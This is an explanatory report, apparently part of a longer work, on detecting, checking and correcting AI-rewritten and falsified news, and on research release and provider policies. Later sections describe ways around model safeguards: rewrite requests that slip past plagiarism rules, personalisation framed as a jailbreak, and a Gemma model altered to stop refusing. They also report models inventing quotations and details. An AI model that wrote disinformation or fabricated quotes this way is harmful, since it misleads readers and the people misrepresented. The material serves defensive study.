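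In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) usefully asked participants to rate the origin and truth of news items on separate scales. Participants gave machine-written and human-written news almost the same scores for origin, and they conclude that people can't tell the two apart. The evidence for this is thin because about 98 per cent of the items were machine-written. If the judgments were spread evenly, only about 46 of the 2,318 concerned human writing, which is too few to rule out a modest difference. The reported totals are also inconsistent, since 1,054 participants who each rated at least five items would have produced at least 5,270 judgments, not 2,318.

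*A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela, 2025) describes a test closer to the Millbrook case, in which people judged whether stories were true. The researchers took ten true stories from South African outlets and had GPT-4o write a false version of each with the same tone and length. One false version kept a police commissioner's real accusations against senior officials but added invented government insiders who attributed the accusations to a personal grudge. Eighty-nine people, 56 of them South African, rated all 20 articles from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true).

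The study reports how far the ratings were from the ideal answer, which is 5 for a true story and 1 for a false one. Converting these distances back into average ratings shows that both South Africans and the other participants found the false versions slightly more believable than the true ones. South Africans gave the false versions 3.49 and the true ones 3.41, while the other participants gave them 3.19 and 2.92. Choosing the middle rating every time would have come slightly closer to the ideal answers than the average participant did.

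The small gap between true and false stories may be due to chance, as the study used only 20 articles and mostly young volunteers. But the results contain no evidence that people could tell the versions apart. South Africans, who relied more on their knowledge of the subject, were better at accepting true stories but worse at rejecting false ones. This fits the worry that the real details in a falsified rewrite make the invented ones easier to believe.

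### Checking the claims

The most direct way to test a story is to compare its claims with evidence from another source. For the Millbrook rewrite, a checker could ask the finance office whether the saving will fund a pay rise, or read the council's budget. This works regardless of the model's style or how well it writes, but the checker needs a record that the story's author doesn't control and enough time to find it.

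A claim is much harder to settle when there is no public record to check it against. Storm-1516's stories often rest on supposed leaks or anonymous insiders, and a story may get a million views before anyone shows that the leak is fake. Denials are some evidence that a story is false, but people would also deny an honest report about corruption.

Automated fact-checkers search for evidence and have a language model compare it with the claim. Wei and colleagues review attacks on this process, including false documents planted in the collection the system searches. A network of news sites can create a milder version of the problem just by repeating a claim on many pages, which can look like separate sources.

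*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested this with 80 false claims about invented people, so the models judging them could rely only on the reports. The table shows the percentage of these claims each model accepted as true. The identical reports appeared under the names of different outlets.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
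|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6 | 71 | 74 |
| phi4 | 21 | 90 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 |

Copies strongly influenced the two smallest models, while Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to accept false claims even without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it accepted every false claim when the three reports had different wording and no note, which is the kind of evidence rewriting produces. The note wasn't a complete solution, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also rejected every true claim that came with it. Newer models may well do better, but any checker, human or automatic, needs to count how many sources a claim has, not how many pages repeat it.

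### Finding the source article

A checker who finds the source article can compare it with the rewrite and easily spot an added pay rise. Wack and colleagues traced many DCWeekly rewrites to their originals through details that both versions shared.

Software that looks for copied wording can't do this. Metales and colleagues used a standard program that breaks articles into overlapping five-word sequences and calculates

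similarity = sequences in both articles ÷ sequences in either article

The program linked articles that scored at least 0.6. It found 92 per cent of lightly cut reprints, but none of the 600 rewrites that three models made of 200 articles.

A model that rewrites a story faithfully has to keep the names, dates and numbers, so these make better evidence. The researchers' second test collects such items, along with quotations, from both articles and calculates

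novelty = items only in the later article ÷ all items in the later article

A novelty score below 0.4 counts as a sign of copying. Every name, date and number in the falsified Millbrook story also appears in the source article, so the story scores 0 and the test links the two. A second reporter at the meeting would probably have named other residents and quoted other figures, which would have raised the score.

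The test recognised between 81 and 91 per cent of the rewrites, depending on which model had written them, and wrongly linked only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports about the same event. It recognised 74 per cent of rewrites when the model had also invented some details, as the author of a false story might. TF-IDF, a much older method that gives rare words more weight, separated rewrites from independent reports about equally well, so news organisations may not need a new method.

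Matching also made the automatic judges less likely to accept false claims. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles and showed the judges only one report from each group of linked articles. Without matching, phi4 accepted between 57 and 67 per cent of false claims. With matching, it accepted 9 per cent for plain copies, 14 per cent for rewrites and 34 per cent for rewrites with invented details. Matching also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

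The novelty score can't identify the lie. "Two extra evenings" and "two fewer evenings" contain the same number, and the invented pay rise contains no name or figure, so somebody still has to compare the texts. The method also needs an archive that includes the source article. Because items have to match exactly, a rewrite in another language would often go undetected, and many of CopyCop's sites publish in a different language from their sources.

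The matching test also misses most rewrites by journalists. It linked only 11 of 63 pairs of articles that people had traced to the same source, such as an agency story or a press release, because reporters tend to add their own names and figures. It cannot match a wholly invented story, which has no source article. But it can still show that the rest of the site consists of rewritten news, which is a good reason to distrust the one story without a match.

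However, a match does not prove wrongdoing. Of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019, the copy detector linked 18.9 per cent to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the 150 linked pairs that the researchers labelled were agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or other licensed material.

Pictures can lead to a source article when the words don't, even across languages. The file names of some CopyCop images, for example, led to the source articles. An image search works only if the original picture is online and the search engine has indexed it. A shared picture is weak evidence by itself because hundreds of outlets may use the same agency photograph. If a site generates its own images, there is no original picture to find.

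### Looking at the website

Analysts can also examine the site instead of the story, looking at its registration date, hosting, page code and file names. The 18 Armenian-language sites, for example, shared an odd naming pattern. One such link can expose a whole network, including sites that have so far published only harmless rewrites. Leftover notes from a model can add evidence of intent.

This work needs technical records and people who can interpret them, and it usually takes longer than a false story takes to spread. A single shared feature can also mislead. DCWeekly used a template that anyone can buy, and an honest publisher's local papers may share hosting, code and much of their text. Several unusual features that appear together, and nowhere else, are much stronger evidence.

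The method helps little when the operators don't run the site, as with the planted stories that began on throwaway social media accounts or at established Turkish outlets. For those stories, a fact-checker has to examine the claims themselves.

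## Can checking or a second rewrite correct the text?

An editor who has the source article can find factual errors in a rewrite by comparing the two closely. Slant is harder to correct. In experiments, models used to remove it often left much of it or changed the facts, and they tended to rate the results too highly.

### Comparing a rewrite with its source

The comparison starts with a list of the facts in the source article. The checker looks for each one in the rewrite, especially names, numbers, quotations and attributions. The list for the falsified Millbrook story looks like this.

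| Source article | Falsified rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted 5–2 on Tuesday to close the branch in June | The same | Match |
| The closure will save $240,000 a year, according to the finance office | The same, plus a pay rise for council members | Addition, credited to the finance office |
| About 60 residents spoke against the plan before the vote | The same | Match |
| The main library will open two extra evenings a week, the mayor said | Two fewer evenings | Reversal |

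A list like this reveals changes and omissions, but a hurried checker could still miss the pay rise because the $240,000 saving appears as expected. So the checker also has to take each claim in the rewrite and look for support in the source.

Software can compare quotations character by character, and it should also flag any words that are in quotation marks in the rewrite but not in the original. Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, had a model rewrite New York Times articles to make them more engaging. One article was about mass dismissals over Zoom at the company formerly called Weight Watchers. The Times paraphrased an employee as saying that she would have preferred a one-on-one conversation with her boss. The model turned this paraphrase into a direct quotation and added the words "not a cold script over Zoom".

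Once the facts match, the checker can look for slant in the wording, in who the sentences show acting, and in the order of the facts. Numbering the source's facts makes a change of order easy to see. If the facts in the Millbrook source are numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, their order in the version that favours the residents is 3, 1, 2, 4. The checker should ask whether a new order or an omission helps one side, since reordering isn't wrong in itself.

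A rewrite that passes all these checks is still only as accurate as its source. If the finance office gave the reporter the wrong figure, a faithful paraphrase will repeat it.

### How often rewrites contain errors

Cheng and colleagues manually reviewed all 983 rewrites in their test set and found that about 3 per cent showed signs of *hallucination*, meaning content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. With a sample of this size, the true rate for the same model and kind of article is probably between 2 and 4 per cent.

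Some of the errors were additions that a reader would have no reason to doubt. In a rewrite about an anti-poverty programme in Paraguay, the model added a 35-year-old neighbour called Gloria Gauto, whose son had died in her arms. In one about protests in Hong Kong, it added a ten-year-old boy who lost his parents in the crowd and found them again with strangers' help. The Weight Watchers rewrite put the layoffs at nearly 9,000 employees, although the company had declined to give a number. In another article, the model wrote that President Nixon sent troops to Kent State University in 1971, when it was Ohio's governor who sent the National Guard there, in 1970.

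Cheng and colleagues conclude that hallucination is not a significant problem in their setting. A newspaper might disagree, since a site that published 100 rewrites a day at this rate would print about three articles with hallucinations daily. The rate may not apply to other newsrooms, however, because the model was an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which is small by current standards, and it was asked for more engaging text, which invites embellishment. A stronger model with a strict instruction to paraphrase would probably invent less, but a newsroom that counted every altered quotation as an error might find more errors.

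### Reading a sample

Few newsrooms that publish hundreds of rewrites a day will compare every one with its source, so they may check a sample. If a share r of all rewrites contains an error and the checker reads n of them, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 0.03 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Checking the sample is therefore quite likely to reveal a problem, but does little to fix it. In an archive of 10,000 rewrites, about 300 would contain errors. The checker would find about three of them, leaving about 297 uncorrected.

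Even if a checker finds no errors in 100 rewrites, the error rate could still be almost 3 per cent. The formula also assumes that the checker notices every error. At that rate, a checker who misses half of the errors has only a 78 per cent chance of finding one in 100 rewrites, and would have to read about 200 to raise the chance to 95 per cent.

Sampling is more useful for a small, consistent slant, which may not be noticeable in any one rewrite. The checker scores each source and its rewrite on the same scale, subtracts the source's score from the rewrite's, and averages the differences. If the differences across n pairs have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the average, which measures its uncertainty, is σ ÷ √n.

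Suppose a model moves stories towards the council by an average of 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3. After 100 comparisons, the standard error is 0.03, as large as the slant, so the result could easily be chance. After 400, it is 0.015 and the slant is just detectable. After 900, it is 0.01 and the slant is clear.

This depends on slant scores, which are often unreliable. A simpler check is to count things that need little judgement, such as how many quotations from residents and from the council the rewrites drop. If the sources quote both sides equally but the rewrites drop residents' quotations twice as often, the editor has found a slant.

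### Letting a model check the facts

Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, tested whether models could catch false claims in model-written news. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM write 92 stories from prompts that contained deliberate errors, such as the wrong date for a tennis final. They then split the stories by hand into 1,337 claims and asked the models whether each was true.

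The table shows GPT-4o's verdicts on 697 claims from its own stories, with and without web search results. Each figure is a percentage of the true claims or of the false claims.

| Verdict | True claims, no search | True claims, with search | False claims, no search | False claims, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 87 | 67 | 38 | 70 |
| Correct, for the wrong reason | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
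| Wrong | 2 | 15 | 5 | 13 |
| None | 11 | 18 | 56 | 16 |

Without a search, GPT-4o mostly gave no verdict on false claims. Searching made it much better at catching them but worse at recognising true ones. It gave 92 wrong verdicts when it searched, 55 of them after the search returned irrelevant results. An editor who relied on such a checker would catch more errors but would also have to overrule it on more correct sentences.

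Without a search, GPT-4o gave a wrong verdict, a wrong reason or no verdict for 80 per cent of the claims from local stories, compared with 39 per cent of those from national stories. A local story, such as one about the Millbrook library, is the kind it would handle worst.

Both models also made more mistakes when checking their own stories. GPT-4o misjudged 4.7 per cent of the claims in its own stories and 1.4 per cent of those in GLM's, while GLM misjudged 2.3 per cent of the claims in its own and 1.7 per cent of those in GPT-4o's. This is a reason to have a different company's model do the checking, but a weak one, because the two sets of stories may not have been equally difficult.

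Current models would probably do better than these, which date from 2024. The task was also harder than checking a rewrite, because Yao and colleagues gave the models no source article. A model that has both texts can notice that "extra" has become "fewer" without knowing anything about Millbrook. But comparing a rewrite with its source and searching the web can give different results. If the rewriting model added a true detail from memory, the detail would pass the web search but fail the comparison.

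### Asking a model to remove the slant

An editor who finds slant in a rewrite may ask a model to remove it. In *Pitfalls of Conversational LLMs on News Debiasing*, Baris Schlicht, Altiok and colleagues (2024) tested this approach with news editors from international media organisations. They drew up five questions for judging an edit: whether the text is now unbiased, whether it keeps the facts, the meaning and the author's style, and whether the grammar is correct.

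Two editors then graded four models' edits of 50 biased sentences from American news outlets. Three of the models were chatbots, and the fourth, T5, was an older model that the researchers had trained on neutrality edits from Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of edits that got the top grade.

| Model | Unbiased | Facts kept | Meaning kept | Style kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 34 | 78 | 82 | 78 |
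| Llama 2 | 86 | 16 | 26 | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 84 | 38 | 32 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 24 | 26 | 8 |

The chatbots removed much more of the bias than T5 did, but they also damaged the text. T5 probably preserved more of the original text because it made fewer changes.

In one of the sentences, two former officials said that state and local authorities had "blind-sided" the Trump administration by agreeing to accept refugees. GPT-4's edit said only that the authorities chose to accept them. "Blind-sided" is a loaded word, but it also means that the administration didn't expect the decision. Leaving that out made the sentence calmer but less accurate. Llama 2 made the opposite mistake when it changed "Wilkens" to "Judge Wilkens", adding a title that was correct but wasn't in the original sentence.

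The researchers also had the three chatbots grade the edits and compared their grades with the editors'. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The highest kappa for any model on any question was 0.20, and most were close to 0. The models tended to give top marks for keeping the facts where the editors gave low ones. These models are now old, and 50 sentences are a small test, but the five questions are still a good checklist for any model's edits.

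In *Neutralizing the Narrative*, Kuo, Chu and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between people and a model on a larger scale. They collected more than 30,000 crime stories from five American outlets and had GPT-4o mini look for bias against racial and religious groups. The model then rewrote biased paragraphs under three instructions. The table shows the percentage of rewritten paragraphs in which people and GPT-4o mini each found no remaining bias.

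| What the model could change | Moderate bias, people | Moderate bias, model | Extreme bias, people | Extreme bias, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author's own wording | 55 | 84 | 32 | 74 |
| Quotations as well | 55 | 85 | 44 | 72 |
| Quotations as well, with more abstract language | 56 | 90 | 45 | 86 |

All three instructions reduced the average bias significantly. But after the edits, people still saw bias in more than half of the paragraphs that had been extremely biased, while the model rated most of them unbiased. A newsroom that let the same model edit and approve the text would overestimate how much bias the edits had removed.

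The treatment of quotations is a more basic problem. The looser instructions required the model to replace biased quotations with a neutral paraphrase and leave the wording of the others alone. Kuo and colleagues defend this because they intend the tool for readers who are sensitive to biased language from any source. For a newspaper, what somebody said is one of the facts, so cutting an angry resident's quotation is an omission that the checking procedure should catch.

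Some newer tools leave the decision to an editor. *AutoJourn* (2026) describes a news-writing system that highlights possibly biased sentences. Users can click a sentence to see the type of bias and the system's confidence. Radwan, ElKady and colleagues (2026) present *UnBias-Plus*, a free toolkit that marks individual phrases, explains what is wrong with each and suggests a replacement. An editor could accept "close" for "axe" and reject a change that loses information, such as the one in the "blind-sided" case.

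The toolkit's makers tested its two models on 350 news samples, half of them biased. The models removed about 58 and 61 per cent of the bias and made up content at rates of 5.3 and 3.6 per cent. The smaller model covered more of the biased words, 85 per cent against 71, but was worse at leaving unbiased text alone. These results may be too favourable, because GPT-4o mini scored the rewrites, and its judgements in the crime-news study were much more lenient than people's. Radwan and colleagues recommend the toolkit as an assistant for reviewers and not as "a final authority on neutrality or fairness".

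Tools that work phrase by phrase or sentence by sentence are also poorly placed to notice a slant in the order of the facts.

### Undoing a known slant

The researchers discussed so far tested whether a text seems less biased after editing. Liu tested more strictly, checking whether a model can undo a slant when the researcher knows exactly what it consists of. This was the second half of the experiment with 60 deliberately slanted articles, each 180 to 260 words long with a list of six to ten facts. Another model, GLM-5.2, had applied each of the three kinds of slant to every article at three strengths, producing 540 slanted versions with the same facts as the originals, along with a record of every edit.

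After reporting what slant they saw, the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models had to produce a "minimally framed rewrite" using their own report. They didn't see the original article, the fact list or the record of edits. Liu measured success with the intervention reversal rate:

reversal rate = edits that the rewrite undid ÷ edits that GLM-5.2 had made

The models scored between 0.834 and 0.840 for keeping the facts, where 1 is perfect, but they reversed only 4.4 to 6.8 per cent of the edits. Recognising the slant helped a little. The models reversed 7.1 per cent of edits (75 of 1,052) when they had correctly identified both the kind of slant and its direction, and 4.9 per cent (139 of 2,832) when they had not.

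| Kind of slant | DeepSeek | Qwen | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded words | 4.7% | 7.8% | 4.1% |
| Grammatical actors | 6.1% | 7.8% | 9.1% |
| Order | 1.2% | 2.5% | 3.8% |

The models did slightly better on the most heavily slanted versions but still reversed fewer than 9 per cent of those edits. Letting the models reason at length before answering raised the reversal rate for DeepSeek, lowered it for Qwen and left it unchanged for Kimi.

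The score for keeping facts may also be too low, because the program that calculated it matched words and numbers and may have counted correct paraphrases as lost facts. But if the missing 0.16 was mostly real losses, an editor wouldn't accept these rewrites even if they were free of slant.

### Does a neutral version have to match the original?

A rewrite can be neutral without restoring the original wording. Suppose the source article uses "close" for the council's vote on the branch, the slanted version uses "axe", and the model's correction uses "shut". The correction doesn't restore the original word, but few readers would call it slanted. Liu told the models they didn't need to restore the exact wording, but the study gives no rule for deciding when a differently worded sentence counts as a reversal, so some of the low figures may reflect strict scoring.

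The objection is strongest for the order of the facts. Even the four facts in the Millbrook item can be arranged in 24 ways, several of them fair. A model without the source can't determine that the original article put the vote first. If its rewrite opens with the saving and turns immediately to the residents' objections, the original order is not restored, but the article may well be balanced.

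These objections still don't justify dismissing the result. In one case, DeepSeek correctly identified that the order of a story favoured the main actor but left the order unchanged, so the slant it had identified remained. The reversal rate for grammatical actors was also below 10 per cent, although there is often an obvious remedy, such as naming the people who made the decision. The experiment is good evidence that these models leave much of a slant in place, though it can't show how slanted the results would seem to readers.

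The experiment also does not show that the original articles were neutral. If one of them already favoured the council, perfectly undoing the rewrite would restore that slant.

A better test of neutrality would be to show readers the original, the slanted version or the correction, without telling them which, and ask them whom the story favours. If readers judged the corrections to be as even-handed as the originals, the different wording wouldn't matter much.

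An editor who still has the source article can avoid most of this difficulty by looking up the original wording and copying "close" back from it. The models in Liu's experiment had to guess the original wording. A second rewrite makes more sense when the source is missing or is itself slanted.

### Edits that opponents accept

Researchers can also judge an edit by asking the readers most likely to complain. *Can AI Debias the News?* took this approach with ten opinion headlines and their short descriptions from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel. The researchers chose headlines that conservatives had found especially untrustworthy.

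In the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced only emotive words. For example, it changed "new attack on the Civil Rights Act" to "new criticism" in a headline about a Trump policy. Among 176 conservatives, the edits made no significant difference to how biased or untrustworthy the headlines seemed. But a separate group who saw both versions side by side rated the edited ones slightly less biased, at 59 instead of 63 on a scale from 0 to 100. Showing people both versions may therefore exaggerate how much ordinary readers, who see only one, would notice.

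In the second experiment, the model could rephrase whole sentences. It rewrote the headline about the Civil Rights Act to say that some people viewed the policy as a licence to discriminate, where the original had stated this as fact. Among 176 conservatives, trust rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and perceived bias fell by 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 6. The 172 liberals also trusted the new versions slightly more.

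This is the best evidence here that a model's edits can make slanted news more acceptable to the other side. But the instruction asked for a "conservative communication style", so the experiment shows that conservatives preferred text written for them, which isn't the same as neutral text. Some of the gain may also have come from changing what the headlines claimed. When other conservatives compared the versions, they reported a changed factual claim in 24 per cent of judgements for the word swaps and 38 per cent for the rephrased headlines. "This policy permits discrimination" and "some people think this policy permits discrimination" are different claims, and evidence for one may not support the other.

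The researchers also had six OpenAI models answer the same questions as if they were the human participants. All six overestimated how far the edits would reduce perceived bias, so an editor can't use simulated readers in place of a test on real ones. The models predicted reductions of 0.24 to 0.44 points for the word swaps, where people showed almost none, and 0.30 to 0.58 points for the rephrased headlines, where the reduction was 0.16 for liberals and conservatives together. The models also predicted that people with strong political identities would respond most, but among real readers only trust in the media made a difference, with the most distrustful responding most.

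### Training the model to hold its slant

Preventing slant may be easier than removing it. Cheng and colleagues found that when GPT-4o mini rewrote New York Times articles to be more engaging, they also became more politically polarising on average. Less engaging rewrites became less polarising. An editor who asks only for a livelier version may therefore also get a more slanted one.

Their remedy was to train an open model on two goals at once. In outline, the training tries to maximise

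w × engagement + (1 − w) × closeness to the preferred slant

where w, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of engagement. Other models judged the results, as did human readers. The trained model made articles more engaging without significantly increasing their polarisation, whereas a model trained only for engagement increased both. Simply telling ChatGPT how much weight to give each goal didn't work, because its rewrites stayed much the same whatever the weights.

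The method is designed to keep the original articles' slant, however, on the assumption that the publisher wants it, rather than to make the text neutral. In a further test, the researchers used it to move articles from centrist outlets slightly to the left. A model trained only on left-wing preferences moved them by 1.29 points on a polarisation scale, while one that balanced left-wing and right-wing preferences moved them by 0.16. A newspaper could use this control to stop rewrites from changing its articles' slant, but it could also help a propagandist choose a slant mild enough to escape notice.

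### Whose idea of neutral?

A sceptic might say that none of these experiments can succeed, because people don't agree on what neutral news looks like. Some of the researchers partly agree. Kuo and colleagues call the identification of bias "fundamentally a subjective endeavor", and Radwan and colleagues note that communities may read the same phrase differently. Partisans also tend to see balanced coverage as biased against their own side, which psychologists call the *hostile media effect*. It therefore isn't sensible to require that neither the council's supporters nor the residents complain about a story, though complaints from both don't prove that it is fair.

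The studies use different standards. The news editors wanted rewrites to preserve the facts, meaning and style. The crime-news study looked for hostility towards racial and religious groups, the headline experiments measured the reactions of partisan readers, and Liu counted reversed edits. One edit can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, if an edit replaces an angry quotation with a calm summary, a bias detector might pass it and a news editor might reject it.

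Treating both sides equally can also be unfair. Suppose the Millbrook council's own accounts show that closing the branch will save only $40,000 a year. A version that gives this figure and the finance office's $240,000 the same weight would look balanced but mislead readers about which figure has evidence behind it. A model told to sound neutral may weaken a well-supported statement just because one side dislikes it.

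The objection is convincing against any tool that promises a neutral version of every story, but much weaker against narrower standards. Two people who disagree about the library can still agree that the source article doesn't mention a pay rise, that "axe" is harsher than "close", and that the rewrite has moved the residents to the top. They can also test whether a model treats the two sides alike by giving it a second version of the story with the roles reversed, so that the council wants to keep the branch and the residents want to close it. If both rewrites use "claim" for the council and "say" for the residents, the model is treating the two sides differently.

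For most rewritten news, a reasonable aim is to add no slant that the source lacked. An editor can check this by comparing the two texts. If the source is already slanted, this doesn't help, and somebody has to decide what a fairer version would say. A newspaper that leaves that decision to a model is still responsible for the result.

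## What do research-only release, provider rules and labelling laws prevent?

Editors can check only their own newsroom's rewrites. Researchers try to limit misuse by restricting access to the false texts and tools they create. AI companies forbid deceptive uses and close accounts that break their rules, and the European Union now requires labels on some machine-written news. These measures mostly restrain people who care about rules or their reputation. A propagandist who runs a model privately can ignore them, although the measures may make the work slower or more expensive.

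### What researchers release

Researchers who study false news often have to generate it, and must then decide who else can access it. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2023), in *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, had ten models write 1,200 news articles supporting 20 false stories, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. The models worked from a title or a short summary, so the articles were not rewrites of real reports. Zugecova, Macko and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation*, built on this work and asked six models to tailor such articles to particular groups, including students, parents and rural residents.

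The table compares what these researchers and three other teams released.

| Study | Public | On request | Not released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vykopal and colleagues | False articles, prompts and code | | |
| Zugecova and colleagues | Code for the analysis | False articles | Prompts and code for generating the articles |
| Yao and colleagues | Example prompts | False articles, labelled as such | |
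| Haak and Schaer | Datasets and a tool for collecting news | 24 models trained to slant text | |
| *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation* | Code (promised) | | News datasets |

Vykopal and colleagues defend full publication by citing the computer security motto that security through obscurity is not security. They argue that experts and the public have a right to know what models can do, and that propagandists can easily find out for themselves. Generating all 1,200 articles through ChatGPT would have cost about $10.

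With help from experts in ethics and law, Zugecova and colleagues weighed publishing only the articles against publishing only the prompts. They considered the prompts more dangerous because someone could reuse the best ones for other false stories with very little effort. They accept that withholding the prompts makes the study harder to repeat. Anyone who gets the articles may use them only for non-commercial research and may not pass them on.

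Yao and colleagues worried instead that if their false stories were openly available, companies might include them in the training data of later models, and those models' test results would no longer be comparable with earlier ones. They also think the general public has little use for the stories.

Haak and Schaer did not release their slanted models because these can reproduce racism and hate speech as well as ordinary partisanship. They cite GPT-4chan, whose public release caused a heated debate even though the model was explicitly intended for research. They still published the training articles because similar collections were already public, they wanted to raise awareness, and people who build bias detectors need examples of biased language.

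Some articles in the datasets behind *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation* may contain libellous claims that publishers have since removed from their websites, and republishing them would keep those claims in circulation. The study's method also makes generated articles follow the structure of real news, which could weaken detectors that look for unnatural structure. The paper nevertheless promises to release the code, but says this version isn't intended for non-researchers.

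### What could someone already do?

A release adds danger only if it lets people do something they couldn't do before, or do it more easily. This added danger is the *marginal risk*:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

By this measure, the finished articles are nearly harmless. They cost less than a cent each to make, and a propagandist who wants to exploit this week's news needs a new article anyway. But the low cost also weakens the case for publishing them, since another researcher could generate a new set for the same $10. The human ratings are much harder to replace, because two people rated each of 840 articles on questions such as how far it supported the false story. These ratings help researchers test automatic scoring but are of little use to a propagandist.

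The case for withholding prompts is stronger, because one good prompt can produce any number of articles, but the benefit is probably still small. Zugecova and colleagues describe how they structured their requests and print descriptions of the target groups, and Vykopal and colleagues had already published the basic prompts. Someone willing to experiment could probably write similar prompts.

Haak and Schaer's restriction prevents even less, because their training articles and method are public and the underlying model, DistilBERT, is small and free. Someone with modest technical skills could train a similar pair of models. The models are also poor tools for rewriting news, because they fill in only one missing word at a time. Both datasets behind *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation* were also available elsewhere, one from other researchers and the other on the data-sharing site Kaggle.

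Requiring people to request access reminds honest users that the material is false and gives the researchers a record of who has it. But a condition such as "for research only" restrains only people who intend to follow it, and the researchers can hardly enforce it against an anonymous operator in another country.

Yao and colleagues' worry about training data is a more convincing reason for restriction. Software that collects training text takes what is openly available and may well ignore a warning label, but it can't fill in a request form. A password-protected archive with the password printed beside it would also keep most of this software out, and researchers wouldn't have to wait for permission.

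### What restriction costs the people building defences

The earlier decision to publish everything made it easier for Zugecova and colleagues to choose detectors of machine-written text. They used Vykopal and colleagues' 1,200 articles, together with 73 human-written false articles, to choose and adjust three detectors. The best one then recognised 99.6 per cent of the new tailored articles. The new collection contained no human-written articles, so this test could not measure false alarms.

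Some defensive tools also need to generate false claims. *Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding texts that support a given false story in different words. For a story such as "carbon dioxide is plant food", a model wrote ten short texts supporting it, and the software searched a collection for similar ones. This scored 0.494 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.299 when the software searched with the story's description alone.

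That best score came from a version of Google's Gemma 3 that someone had altered to stop it refusing requests. The ordinary version scored 0.468, so the altered one was only slightly more useful. Upravitelev and colleagues warn that their work could encourage others to train models specifically for disinformation, and they leave open whether anyone should release such models publicly. Releasing a model of that kind would add more risk than releasing a folder of old articles, especially if the model came with working software for finding, rewriting and posting news.

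The marginal-risk argument can miss the combined effect of several releases, because each one changes the starting point for the next. Suppose ten releases each save a propagandist 10 per cent of the remaining work. Each saving looks minor, but together they remove about 65 per cent of the original work, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. The argument is strongest when the same capability is already cheap and widely available, as it is for ordinary false articles.

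### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI faced a similar decision in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but held back the largest version, partly for fear that people would use it to generate misleading news. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had released their own copy. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

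It is hard to say whether the delay helped. It may have given researchers time to study the model and prepare detectors, or the danger may have been small from the start. A company can delay a release like this only until somebody else builds an equivalent, which in this case took about six months.

GPT-2's eventual public release was useful for research on bias. Gupta and colleagues trained one copy on left-leaning news and another on right-leaning news, and Wang and colleagues trained the model repeatedly on its own output. Neither experiment would have been possible with a model available only through a chat window.

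### What AI companies forbid

In August 2023, the rules for OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard prohibited plagiarism. *Plagiarism-Bot?* (Brewster, Wang and Palmer, 2023) describes how easily a user could break them. An analyst at NewsGuard pasted a New York Times article into ChatGPT and asked for a more captivating version that would rank better in searches. ChatGPT produced about 600 words almost immediately. NewsGuard emailed both companies twice about websites that were copying news this way and got no reply.

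One of those sites published the model's refusal to rewrite copyrighted material from the Financial Times, but the rest of the page was a reworked version of the newspaper's story.

A ban on plagiarism is hard to enforce because a forbidden request looks like an ordinary one. Journalists at Reach, for example, use software to reword their own company's articles. The provider can't tell from the article and the instruction whether the user has permission, will credit the source or plans to hide an invented story among the rewrites.

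Refusals work better when a request is openly about a well-known falsehood, but even then they have been unreliable. In Vykopal and colleagues' tests, the open model Falcon refused 35 of 120 requests and answered another 11 with a disclaimer. ChatGPT refused three and answered 12 with a disclaimer. Vicuna and the largest version of GPT-3 did neither. In an earlier round, in March 2023, ChatGPT had refused or added a disclaimer 25 times, so a company's safeguards can weaken between tests.

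The models also contradicted famous hoaxes, such as the one about vaccines and autism, more often than regional ones. Vykopal and colleagues suggest that the training data contained less about the regional stories. A model is less likely to contradict a false story about a town like Millbrook, because its training data may include evidence that vaccines don't cause autism but can't include the fact that the council has no plans for a pay rise.

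In the later study, Google's Gemma 2 refused about two-thirds of requests, while GPT-4o refused at most 1 per cent. Zugecova and colleagues also found that models refused less often when the request named a target group, and least often when it described the group in detail. They give the refusal rates as 5.2, 4.5 and 3.5 per cent, but these seem to be shares of all 2,268 articles, because they add up to the overall refusal rate of about 13 per cent. As shares of each kind of request, they would be about 16, 14 and 11 per cent.

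Zugecova and colleagues describe personalisation as a *jailbreak*, meaning a way around a model's safeguards. That seems too strong, because most of the refusals came from one model and the personalised requests were longer, which may explain why they were refused less often. The tests are also too old to show how often today's commercial models refuse.

A company can learn more from an account's history than from a single request. One request to rewrite a French news story is unremarkable, but thousands of rewrites all attacking President Macron's government would look like a campaign. OpenAI could presumably link Russian and Iranian operations to ChatGPT because their requests went through its service. Closing an account interrupts an operation, but the operators can open another or switch to a different model.

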